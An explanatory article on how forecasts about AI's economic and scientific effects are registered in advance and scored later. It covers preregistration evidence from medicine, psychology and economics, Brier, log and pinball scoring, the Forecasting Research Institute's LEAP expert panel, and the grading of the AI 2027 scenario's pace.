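# Registering forecasts of AI's economic and scientific effects in advance, and checking them later

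## What it means to register a forecast

Registering a forecast means publishing a prediction before anyone knows the outcome, in enough detail that others can later check whether it came true. The practice comes from medicine, where researchers running large trials began to declare in advance what they would measure. Psychologists and experimental economists followed in the early 2010s, and research groups, economists and forecasters now apply it to AI's effects on the economy and on science. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) reviewed predictions of when AI systems will do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, and concluded that the field lacks resolved forecasts, meaning predictions whose outcomes are known and could show how accurate the forecasters are.

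The claim that AI will transform productivity can't be shown to be wrong as stated, because it has no deadline and no threshold for what counts as "transform", and economists use "productivity" for several different quantities. Turning it into a registered forecast takes six decisions.

Registering a forecast starts with choosing a measure. Labour productivity in the US nonfarm business sector is a reasonable candidate. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates it by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. Total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more labour and capital do not explain, is another candidate and could give a different answer.

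A registered forecast also has to name its data source, including the data vintage, which is the version of a statistic published on a given date, before later revisions. On 5 November 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics put third-quarter US productivity growth at an annualised 3.6%, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). On 8 December, the Bureau's *Productivity and Costs* (2026) raised the figure to 4.9%. A forecast of "more than 4%" would therefore have been wrong by the first figure and right by the second. Growth over the year to that quarter changed much less, from 2.1% in the Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4% after the revision, which is a good reason to forecast over longer periods. Figures for longer periods are still revised, though. Earlier in 2026, the Bureau raised its estimate of average growth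 over the business cycle to date from 2.0% to 2.2%.

The date and the probability are easier to write down, though not easier to choose. A forecaster might give a 70% chance that average growth over two years exceeds some threshold. A quantile forecast gives more information because it lists several values and the chance that the outcome falls below each one. For example, it might give a 10% chance of growth below 1.6%, a 50% chance of growth below 2.8%, and a 90% chance of growth below 4.0%.

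A baseline forecast is a simple rival prediction, such as "the past trend continues", and the choice of trend matters a great deal. The Bureau of Labor Statistics gives average growth of 1.5% a year from the end of 2007 to the end of 2019, 2.3% since then, and 2.2% since 1947. A result of 2.3% would look like a marked acceleration compared with the years before 2020, but like no change compared with the years after. Baselines also help show how much expert judgement adds. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) bases that conclusion on five studies in which behavioural scientists predicted the results of experiments.

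Last comes the time stamp: the forecaster publishes the text somewhere that records the date and does not allow later edits. With invented probabilities, the result might read:

> There is a 70% chance that US nonfarm business labour productivity will grow by more than 2.3% a year, on average, from the third quarter of 2026 to the third quarter of 2028. This forecast will be checked using the figures for both quarters in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' revised release for the third quarter of 2028. The baseline assumes that the trend since the end of 2019 continues, which gives growth above 2.3% a 50% chance. This forecast was published on 15 December 2026.

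The second sentence contains the resolution criteria, the written rules that define which outcome counts as which answer and who or what decides. Somebody who thinks 2.4% growth is not a transformation should object to the threshold, because the objection reveals a disagreement that the original claim hid. The forecast also doesn't cover why productivity might rise. Working out how much of a change AI caused, known as attribution, is a separate and harder task.

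### Where the practice comes from

Clinical researchers, like forecasters, can make their work look more successful by choosing how to judge it after the results are in. A heart-disease trial measures many things, such as deaths, heart attacks, blood pressure and the thickness of artery walls. If the researchers wait for the data before deciding which of these the trial was about, they can usually find one that improved. To prevent this, they enter their main measure, or primary outcome, in a public trial registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov in the United States, before the results exist. A pre-analysis plan also fixes the statistical tests and the rules for excluding data.

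*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examines how published trial results changed when registration was introduced. It covers 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) reported a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 (8%) of the 25 published later.

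This before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000, because none of the earlier trials were registered before publication and all of the later ones were. Kaplan and Irvin checked some of the alternatives. The later trials were not harder tests that compared new drugs with effective existing ones, since 64% of them used a placebo, against 60% before. The strongest evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 registered trials found significant benefits on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. Without registration, the researchers could have presented many of those as the main result.

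Psychology has more studies, but their results are harder to interpret. Its strictest form of registration is the registered report, in which a journal reviews the plan and decides whether to publish before anyone has results. *An Excess of Positive Results* compared the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports and 152 ordinary papers. The data supported that hypothesis in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Part of the gap must come from journals no longer being able to reject a study for finding nothing, and part from researchers losing the freedom to adjust their analysis.

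When researchers only post a plan online, preregistered studies can report positive results about as often as other studies. In *Preregistration in practice*, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) matched 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that had no registration. Positive results made up 69% of the first group and 68% of the second. The preregistered studies had larger samples (a median of 216 against 116), and their researchers more often calculated the sample size they needed beforehand. But van den Akker and colleagues found no convincing evidence that registration had stopped *p*-hacking, the practice of adjusting an analysis until it crosses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

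Evidence from economics is similar. In *Do Preregistration and Preanalysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) gathered 15,992 test statistics from randomised trials in 15 leading journals. Registration alone made no meaningful difference to the pattern of these statistics, but trials with a complete pre-analysis plan showed significantly less *p*-hacking. Brodeur and colleagues concluded that the plan matters more than the act of registering.

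Evidence from parapsychology, the study of psychic abilities, supports this reading. One of the field's journals ran a forerunner of registered reports from 1976 to 1992, and since 2012 the field has also had a registry at the University of Edinburgh. The registry's administrators review each plan for a confirmatory study, ask for changes to almost all of them, and do not let researchers alter or withdraw a plan once testing begins. Wiseman and Watt (2026), in *Study preregistration*, found that 16% of the hypotheses in that registry came out significant, against 46.6% in unregistered papers from the same journals. The field is a useful test case because psychic effects may well not exist, in which case only about one properly run test in twenty should succeed by luck. Studies were not randomly assigned to registration, and the registered ones may have been better in other ways. Still, the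 results across these fields are easier to explain if the protection comes from detail and scrutiny than if it comes from the label "preregistered". For a forecast, the equivalent of a detailed plan is a set of precise resolution criteria.

Economists have adopted preregistration quickly. The American Economic Association opened its registry for randomised trials in 2013. *Pre-Registration and Pre-Analysis Plans in Experimental Economics* (Imai, Toussaert and colleagues, 2025) counts seven papers with a preregistered experiment in 19 leading journals in 2017. For 2023, it gives 190 in one place and 179 in another. Of the 519 researchers who answered its survey, 86% had preregistered at least one study. Imai and colleagues also note that when a study uses existing data, nobody can easily verify that the researchers wrote the plan before they looked. Forecasts about 2028 avoid this problem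 because the data do not exist yet.

### Forecasting the results of research

Preregistering a study fixes the test in advance, but it need not record how likely anyone thought each result was. In *Predict science to improve science*, DellaVigna, Pope and Vivalt (2019) proposed systematically collecting forecasts of research results before the results exist.

DellaVigna and colleagues gave three reasons for recording forecasts in advance. First, scientists judge a new finding partly by how surprising it is, but there was no systematic record of what they had believed beforehand, so a critic could always say that everybody knew it already. Second, journals rarely publish null results, but recorded forecasts could help change that. If experts expected a job-training scheme to raise earnings by 10% and the trial finds no effect, their forecast shows that the result is surprising. Third, a track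 record would show whose predictions deserve weight. In their example, a city wants a more diverse police force, and its advisers have a dozen ideas for reaching minority applicants but a sample large enough to test only three. With several years of scored forecasts, the advisers could drop the ideas least likely to work.

On the Social Science Prediction Platform, which DellaVigna and Vivalt lead, research teams post short surveys describing their studies, and visitors predict the results. A panel of academics is paid to forecast regularly, so that even obscure projects attract a few dozen predictions. A public leaderboard shows the ten best forecasters. According to the platform, the *Journal of Development Economics* now encourages authors on its registered-reports track to post their studies there before outcome data are available. The platform reached 100 projects in January 2025, with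 more than 4,700 forecasters.

### Calibration and scoring

A forecaster is well calibrated if events they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. Checking this takes a long series of forecasts, because a single 70% event that fails to happen does not prove the forecast was wrong. Calibration is also not enough on its own. If 30% of the events on a list happen, a forecaster who gives every event a 30% chance is perfectly calibrated but has not shown which ones to expect. Scoring rules therefore grade each forecast against its outcome, so that both calibration and the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones count.

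The most common is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not:

Brier score = (*p* − *o*)²

Lower scores are better. The 70% productivity forecast above would score (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if growth exceeded 2.3%, and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it did not. The baseline, at 50%, scores 0.25 either way. So the forecaster beats the baseline by 0.16 if growth exceeds 2.3% and loses to it by 0.24 if it does not.

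The log score looks only at the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

Log score = −ln(probability given to the actual outcome)

Under the log rule, a lower score is again better, although some forecasting sites flip the sign. If growth fell short, the forecaster who said 70% had given that outcome 30% and would score −ln(0.3) = 1.20. A forecaster who had said 99% would score −ln(0.01) = 4.61. The second forecaster's penalty is nearly four times the first's under the log rule, but only twice as large under the Brier rule (0.98 against 0.49). A forecaster who calls something impossible and then sees it happen gets an infinite penalty under the log rule. The log score suits questions where overconfidence about rare events is the main worry.

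Quantile forecasts need a different formula, the quantile or pinball loss. For a quantile level *τ* (0.9 for the 90% value), a forecast value *q* and an outcome *y*:

Loss = *τ* × (*y* − *q*) if *y* is at or above *q*, and (1 − *τ*) × (*q* − *y*) if *y* is below *q*

In the example, the 90% value was 4.0%. If growth came in at 3.0%, the loss would be 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.1. If it came in at 5.0%, the loss would be 0.9 × 1.0 = 0.9. Both misses are one percentage point, but the second loss is nine times as large because the forecaster had given growth above 4.0% only a 10% chance. The score for a full quantile forecast is the sum of the losses at each level.

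All three are proper scoring rules: a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting what he or she really believes. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose the forecaster believes the probability is *b* and reports *p*. The expected score is

*b*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *b*)*p*² = *b*(1 − *b*) + (*p* − *b*)²

The first term on the right does not depend on the reported probability. The second is a penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *p* equals *b*. Someone who believes 70% but reports 90% to sound impressive expects to score 0.25 instead of 0.21.

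Some rules that look reasonable fail this test. If an organiser scored people on the unsquared gap between *p* and *o*, with lower scores being better, the same person would expect a score of 0.42 from honestly reporting 70% and 0.30 from claiming certainty. The rule would therefore reward exaggeration. Even a proper rule encourages honest forecasts only when forecasters care about their average score. If a contest rewards only the winner, it can be sensible to give a long-shot answer.

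### Two reasons to bother

Supporters of registered forecasts make two separate claims for them, and evidence for one does little for the other.

The claim about calibration is that forecasters learn by stating a probability, seeing what happens, and adjusting. People do seem to need this feedback. In DellaVigna and Pope's *Predicting Experimental Results* (2016), 208 academic experts forecast the results of 15 experimental treatments, and the findings about their accuracy surprised them. The average forecast beat 96% of the individual ones, and experts with more citations or higher academic rank were no more accurate. DellaVigna and Vivalt later analysed all 53,298 forecasts on the platform's first 100 projects, 66 of which had results, in *Forecasting Social Science* (2025). On average, forecasters overestimated treatment effects, and those who were more confident were less accurate.

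It is much less clear whether feedback then fixes the problem. DellaVigna and Vivalt found higher accuracy in a panel of motivated repeat forecasters, but not among repeat forecasters in general. Practice alone should have helped both groups, so the panel's advantage may come from who joined it. These studies also measure how accurately people predict the size of effects, which is related to calibration but not the same. There is firmer evidence that the people who use the forecasts can learn from them. The team behind the Social Science Prediction Platform reports that researchers can plan better studies if they average a small crowd's predictions, shrink them towards realistic effect sizes and give more weight to people with good records, all of which requires a scored archive.

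Registration can make a forecast more credible, because readers can tell foresight from hindsight only if the prediction is dated. The medical and psychological comparisons suggest that hindsight had been shaping a good share of published findings. Economists surveyed by Imai and colleagues put more trust in a significant result when the test was preregistered, and 70% said they check the registration at least some of the time when they review a paper. Such checks are needed because registration doesn't stop researchers from changing what they report. Wiseman and Watt cite evidence that in about a third of registered clinical trials the published primary outcome differs from the registered one, a discrepancy that can be counted only because the trials were registered.

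Forecasters can also cheat by registering fifty predictions and later mentioning only the five that came true. Date-stamping each prediction doesn't prevent this, so readers need the complete list, including misses and abandoned questions.

People who accept all this still disagree about how to record expectations about AI, or whether to try. Some want standing panels of experts to answer scored questions every year. Others want people who make bold claims to publish their own predictions and grade them publicly. Many economists prefer forecasts conditional on how capable AI becomes, so that errors about the technology can be distinguished from errors about the economy. Advocates of bets and prediction markets trust a forecast more when its author stands to lose money if it is wrong. Sceptics would rather measure what AI is already doing.

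## The case for standing expert panels with scored questions

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited a panel of AI experts, called the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which it plans to survey about once a month for at least three years. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that people make bold claims about AI but rarely turn them into forecasts that could prove wrong. They quote Elon Musk's statement of December 2024 that AI would almost certainly exceed the intelligence of all humans combined by 2030. Musk gave a date and a probability (about 100%) but no way to measure combined human intelligence, so believers and sceptics could both claim in 2030 that they were right.

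Earlier researchers who surveyed AI experts mostly approached authors at computer science conferences and rarely went back to the same people. If a later survey with different respondents produces higher numbers, nobody can tell whether experts changed their minds or the difference comes from the sample. Many of these surveys also paid people the same amount whatever they answered, so respondents had no financial reason to give a forecast instead of a hope or a fear. Murphy and colleagues want to question the same people repeatedly, write the resolution criteria beforehand and reward accuracy. They can then see who changed their minds and, as results come in, whose forecasts deserve weight.

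### How LEAP works

In the first three surveys, 339 experts took part: 119 who work on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people in the AI industry and 68 economists. The institute wanted people whom policymakers would be likely to consult, so it invited highly cited researchers, authors of top-rated conference papers, contributors to leading AI models, economists who study technology, and staff at prominent think tanks. The panel also has 60 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

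The institute's lists of experts held about 4,000 names, so fewer than one in ten took part. Those who did differed from the invitees as a whole. Of the respondents, 28% had ties to effective altruism, compared with 14% of invitees. That movement tries to work out how to do the most good and takes a strong interest in catastrophic risks from AI. Only 8% of respondents worked at a leading AI lab, compared with 18% of invitees. Murphy and colleagues reweight the answers to correct for such differences and report that the headline results barely change. But reweighting can't correct for traits that nobody recorded, and willingness to forecast AI every month may be one of them. The funder also has a view of the subject. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel* records a grant of $1,071,000 over two years, made as part of the foundation's work on potential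 risks from advanced AI.

Each survey has five or six questions. Panelists see the resolution criteria and any recent data on the quantity they are forecasting. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters earn $1,000. The institute adds prizes for accuracy, which it calculates with proper scoring rules. In the first three surveys, the median expert spent 44 minutes per survey and the median superforecaster spent 90.

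Panelists also explain their forecasts in writing, which is useful because people can give the same number for different reasons. Some who expected AI to use relatively little American electricity thought permits, cooling water and transmission lines would hold back new data centres. Others thought AI companies would build them abroad. If AI's share of US electricity stays low, the written reasons will help show who understood why.

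For a quantity such as electricity use, each panelist typically gives a quantile forecast with values at the 25%, 50% and 75% levels. The institute's headline figure is the median of the experts' 50% values. It also fits a curve to each expert's three values and combines the curves into a pooled distribution, whose variance has two parts:

Total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

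Each expert's own uncertainty increases the left-hand part, and disagreement between experts increases the right-hand part. Across the first three surveys the two were almost equal, at 49% and 51%. The large share from disagreement is reasonably good news for a scored panel, because results can show which of two disagreeing experts was closer. The pooled distribution only describes opinion, and readers shouldn't take it for the institute's best forecast. Its tails depend on the type of curve used, and Murphy and colleagues cite research showing that combining well-calibrated forecasts in this way produces a badly calibrated one.

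Once enough questions resolve, the institute intends to identify the most accurate panelists and look at what they expect in the longer run. If one school of thought expects AI to transform the economy by 2040 and another does not, a policymaker could check which had done better on questions about 2026 and 2027. The plan assumes that short-run accuracy carries over to larger questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* explains that the institute had already set out to test this assumption in its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Scores may also differ little by profession, since economists, computer scientists, industry staff and policy researchers gave broadly similar forecasts in the first three surveys, and most of the disagreement was between individuals.

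### What the experts expected

In 2025, the median expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. A quarter of experts expected 9% or less, and a quarter expected 30% or more. The panelists saw a baseline of 2%, which came from an early version of a paper by the economist Alexander Bick and colleagues. A later version gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6% for November 2024, and Murphy and colleagues now use the midpoint, 4.1%. They describe the forecast as a more than fourfold rise, but the panelists thought they were predicting a ninefold rise and might have answered differently if they had seen the higher figure.

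The institute put AI's share of US electricity consumption at about 1%. The median expert expected 7% in 2030 and 12% in 2040, and three-quarters of experts expected at least 5% in 2030. The median expert also expected daily use of AI for companionship or emotional support to rise from 6% of adults to 15% in 2030 and 30% in 2040. Experts disagreed much more about driverless cars. The median expert expected them to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, but the middle half of the pooled distribution runs from about 7% to 46%.

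Global private investment in AI was $130 billion in 2024, and the median forecast for 2030 was $260 billion. The median expert gave a 25% chance of $175 billion or less and a 25% chance of $400 billion or more. The institute will score these forecasts against a series from Our World in Data, a website that compiles statistics. That series covers only certain private deals and may leave out companies' internal research, government funding and much of the spending on data centres. Total spending on AI could therefore grow far faster than the figure used for scoring.

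The median expert also expected white-collar employment to grow by 2% between January 2025 and December 2030, compared with 6.8% if the recent trend continued. The institute did not ask what would cause the slowdown, and Murphy and colleagues say this question can't isolate AI's effect, so the gap is not an estimate of jobs lost to AI.

The public expected less change than the experts on most measures. The median member of the public expected AI to assist with 10% of work hours in 2030. Superforecasters' forecasts were close to the experts' but slightly more cautious. Leaders of AI companies expected far more change than any of these groups, although their public statements are often too vague to compare with a LEAP forecast.

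Later survey waves have added more economic and social questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* covers Wave 10, which ran from 16 June to 7 July 2026. The median expert estimated that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to go without AI for a month in 2026. Panelists expected average life satisfaction worldwide to stay almost flat, even if AI progressed rapidly. The institute asked for separate forecasts of GDP growth and several other measures under different scenarios of AI progress.

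### How their views changed

Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, was the first to repeat a question from Wave 1. The institute had asked where AI would rank by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7 ("technology of the decade"), electricity at 8 ("technology of the century"), and agriculture at 9 ("technology of the millennium"). Level 10 is for changes comparable to the rise of humans.

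Experts who answered both times raised their average forecast from 7.86 to 8.06, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The share of these experts who thought "technology of the century" was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. Superforecasters raised their average forecast more, from 7.50 to 7.89, and the public's barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

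Some individual forecasts moved much more than the average, in both directions. Among the participants, 15% raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one. Two separate surveys could have found the same rise in the average without showing that some people had sharply lowered their forecasts. The comparison leaves out everyone who stopped answering. It includes 264 experts and superforecasters, whereas about 400 had taken part in at least one of the first three waves.

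These changes show that panelists reconsidered, but not that they became more accurate. Another Wave 8 question gives an early hint about accuracy. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, estimates the length of software task, measured in human working time, that an AI model can complete 80% of the time. When the survey opened, the highest estimate was 1.5 hours, and the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published an estimate of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the median expert had predicted by the end of the year had therefore occurred within three weeks of the survey's opening.

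A monthly survey may be too slow to keep up with AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) describes a dashboard, launched by the institute in September 2026, on which AI models forecast catastrophic risks in close to real time. The dashboard shows that the institute sees a need for more frequent updates, though it doesn't replace the panel's economic questions.

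The main test of the panel will be how well its forecasts score. The institute's summaries of Waves 8, 9 and 10 include no scores, although panelists had made some forecasts for the end of 2025, including one for AI-assisted work hours.

### The scenario question

Most readers of an expert survey probably want to know whether AI progress will be slow or rapid, but there will be no published statistic in 2030 that settles this. The institute tried to make the question scorable by having the panel judge the answer. In Wave 1 it described three scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes prize-worthy novels, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, AI is a useful assistant but doesn't transform society. The moderate scenario falls between these. The institute asked panelists to predict what percentage of LEAP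 panelists would choose each scenario in 2030 as the best match for what had happened. The experts' average answers were 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow.

The first version of the white paper presented these figures as probabilities, reporting that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario. But a share of votes is not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Yarrow Bouchard, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, noticed the mismatch. Another contributor, writing as titotal, set out its consequences in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, which pointed out that the institute had mixed up three questions. The survey question was about the share of panelists who would choose "rapid", but a footnote in the white paper described a question about the chance that the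 panel would choose "rapid", and the main text treated the answers as the chance that progress would actually be rapid.

These questions have different answers even for a forecaster who reasons perfectly. In titotal's example, a forecaster gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The forecaster also thinks that the panel would recognise rapid progress 90% of the time, and would wrongly declare it 20% of the time if progress were slower. The chance that the panel's verdict is "rapid" is then:

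0.23 × 0.90 + 0.77 × 0.20 = 0.36

So the honest answer about the verdict is 36%, although the forecaster's own probability of rapid progress is 23%.

Asking for a share of panelists adds another complication. Suppose the forecaster expects 90% of panelists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% to choose it otherwise. The institute scores by squared error, so the best answer is the probability-weighted average of the two shares, which is again 36%, even though the forecaster is certain that the true share will be either 90% or 20%. If the institute scored by absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, the more likely share.

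Working backwards from the published 23% is just as awkward. If a forecaster with these expectations about the panel answered 23%, their implied chance of rapid progress would be only (0.23 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20), or about 4%. If they expected 10% of panelists to choose "rapid" by mistake, instead of 20%, the implied chance would be about 16%. It would be 23% if they were sure the panel would be unanimous and right.

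All of this assumes that panelists did the calculation, and most probably didn't. The question was three and a half pages long, including the scenario descriptions, and titotal reports that the superforecaster David Mathers admitted misreading it. If most panelists just gave their own probability of rapid progress, the original report was roughly right by accident. Nobody knows how many did, so we can't recover what the experts believed by correcting the text.

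The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the white paper, which now reports that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It made the same change to its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, also defended the design, using the example of a stubborn panelist who will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Karger argued that it's still useful to have this panelist predict what his peers will say, because researchers can then reward him for accuracy and separate his own view from the panel's. In reply, titotal pointed out that one number can't separate the two, because a panelist who trusts the panel and sees a 50% chance of rapid progress may give the same answer as one who thinks the panel will vote at random.

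Karger also argued that the white paper's five main findings each rest on several pieces of evidence, so one flawed question among 18 does little damage. That seems fair, and titotal largely accepted it. But few of the other questions were about AI progress in general, and people tend to quote a single figure from a survey. A later dispute was also about how the institute summarised its results. In *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026), Good Judgment objects that a blog post on Wave 5 was less nuanced than the full report about when superforecasters expected AI to overtake them at forecasting. Good Judgment maintains the official list of superforecasters, so it has an interest in how they compare with AI.

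Bouchard also objected to the scenarios themselves. The slow scenario already included robots in some homes that could make coffee and load a dishwasher, though slowly and with occasional help, and panelists had no option for anything less. Yet Murphy and colleagues summarised it as a plateau near current levels, with few improvements. An expert who expected no useful household robots by 2030 and one who expected the robots described would both have had to predict votes for "slow".

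### What a panel's vote can and cannot settle

Panel-judged questions let an organiser score forecasts about things no agency measures, such as whether AI has reached human level. Without them, a scored survey would have to stick to benchmarks and official statistics and would miss much of what people disagree about. Asking people what others will say can also make them more candid, because they don't have to defend the answer as their own.

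The drawback of settling questions by a panel vote is that every forecast becomes partly a prediction of how the panel will vote. Some members will leave before 2030 and others may join, so nobody knows exactly who will vote. The voters will also have seen the panel's earlier forecasts, and some could win prize money depending on the result. No one person can swing a vote of hundreds, but the result could be biased if many voters want to have been right.

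The institute's later wording avoids part of the problem by asking for a probability directly, so nobody has to convert a share of votes into one. Wave 8 asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP panelists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. The median expert answered 80% and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The definition of AGI still needs care, because the institute's summary gives two versions. The main text requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. A footnote requires it to beat the top human performance on the vast majority of such tasks, and sets no cost limit.

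Another remedy, which titotal proposed, is to ask panelists directly how likely they think each scenario is, and then ask separate, scorable questions about how the panel will vote. The direct answers would earn no accuracy prize, but readers would know what the experts believed. The main drawback is a longer survey. Tired respondents make mistakes too, so the institute would have to drop something else.

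Strict factual criteria make a panel vote unnecessary but can exclude events that many people would count. In Wave 9, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2030. On 12 June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government ordered the suspension of foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the order did not count because Anthropic had already released the models. A panel could have considered the order's practical effect, but forecasters would then have had to predict how their colleagues would judge it.

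## The case for publishing one's own predictions and grading them

LEAP's panelists answer separate questions, and their answers don't have to be consistent with one another. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo, prefers to write out one possible future in full and compare it with events as they happen. In its scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, a fictional company called OpenBrain automates programming in early 2027 and builds superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by the end of that year. Co-author Eli Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the group wrote the scenario because many people say AI could take over, but few work through what that would look like.

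Writing a detailed scenario means forecasting many connected trends at once. One scenario predicted that the leading AI company's revenue would reach an annualised $55 billion in 2026, so its authors also had to predict the company's valuation ($2.5 trillion), how much computing power it would use and how much of its research AI would do. Readers can later check which of these trends kept pace with the scenario and which fell behind.

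The detail also makes it almost certain that some part of the story will be wrong. If a scenario made 15 independent predictions, each with an 80% chance of coming true, the chance of all 15 coming true would be only about 3.5%. Kokotajlo and his co-authors therefore ask how fast the world is moving along the path they described, rather than whether every part of the story happened. They also point out that 2027 was the single year they considered most likely for artificial general intelligence, but their median dates were later. Progress somewhat slower than in the scenario would therefore not contradict what they believed.

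### Turning a story into a speed

Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Write a detailed, concrete path for how the future will go.
2. Wait.
3. Check whether events are roughly following the path or heading somewhere else. If they are following it, estimate their speed relative to the scenario.
4. Speed up or slow down the forecast of what comes next by the same factor.

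The third step produces the pace multiplier:

Pace multiplier = speed of actual progress / speed the scenario predicted

A multiplier of 1 means that events are on schedule, and 0.5 means that they are moving half as fast.

SWE-bench Verified, a test made of 500 real programming problems, makes a simple example. The best AI score was 72% when the scenario appeared. The scenario predicted 85% by mid-2025, and the best actual score was 74.5%. The share of the predicted gain that occurred was therefore:

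(74.5 − 72) / (85 − 72) = 2.5 / 13 = 0.19

So AI systems made about a fifth of the predicted improvement. Lifland and Kokotajlo's grade is instead a multiplier that compares the actual speed of progress with the predicted speed, whereas a share of the gain compares two levels on a fixed date. OpenAI's valuation illustrates their method more clearly. It was $300 billion when the scenario appeared. The scenario predicted that the leading company would reach $500 billion in June 2025, about two and a half months later, but OpenAI took six months, until October. Dividing two and a half by six gives about 0.42, close to the 44% that Lifland later quoted in a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts.

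When a quantity grows exponentially, comparing its actual gain with the predicted gain can give a very different result from comparing how many times it doubled. Suppose a scenario has revenue doubling every six months, from $1 billion to $4 billion in a year, and actual revenue reaches only $2 billion. Revenue has grown by a third of the predicted amount, but it has doubled once instead of twice, so it is doubling at half the predicted speed.

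### The grades so far

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. The averages they displayed, which combine categories of prediction, ranged from 58% to 66%. Across the individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median was 84%.

OpenAI's annualised revenue was slightly ahead of schedule, at about $20 billion against a predicted $18 billion, but its valuation was well behind. Growth in computing power was mostly on pace, although Lifland and Kokotajlo could only guess whether any company had done a much larger training run than that of GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from February 2025. They judged most qualitative predictions to be on pace too. One exception was the scenario's claim that OpenBrain's rivals would be three to nine months behind it. They estimated the real gap between the top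 American companies at zero to two months.

Step four adjusts the later dates by dividing their distance from publication by 0.65. The scenario's year of rapid change, 2027, runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. The adjusted period runs from about 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo got the same dates, then moved them to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 because they expected companies to add computing power and staff more slowly.

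An earlier outside check, *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025), was more favorable. It concluded that the world was about one month behind the scenario at the end of September 2025, and that essentially every prediction for August had come true by then. Because the scenario had covered only about five months, a one-month delay implies progress at about 0.8 times the scenario's pace. The claim about "every prediction" is also hard to reconcile with results on SWE-bench Verified, where the best score was still below 85% at the end of the year.

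Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead regraded the scenario in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) and raised the estimated pace to between 70% and 90%, depending on the measures and the method of averaging. They used 75% as their working figure. At that pace, AI would take over programming in mid-2027, compared with early 2028 at 60%. The largest error was in predicting how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, which had not increased according to the survey they had chosen to measure it. They also counted most of the scenario's mid-2026 chapter as a miss, because the Chinese government did not appear to have merged the country's AI projects.

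Revenue, meanwhile, was well above what the scenario had projected. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, notes that the scenario had the largest AI company earning an annualised $38 billion in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion.

In the latest update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in November that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7, which would put this trend five months ahead of the scenario. They based this on an estimate by METR that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Under the log rule, the penalty for giving 4% to something that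 happens is 3.2, compared with 0.7 for a forecast of 50%. The estimate of 1.7 is uncertain, because METR would not have been surprised by a total speed-up anywhere between 1.3 and 3.

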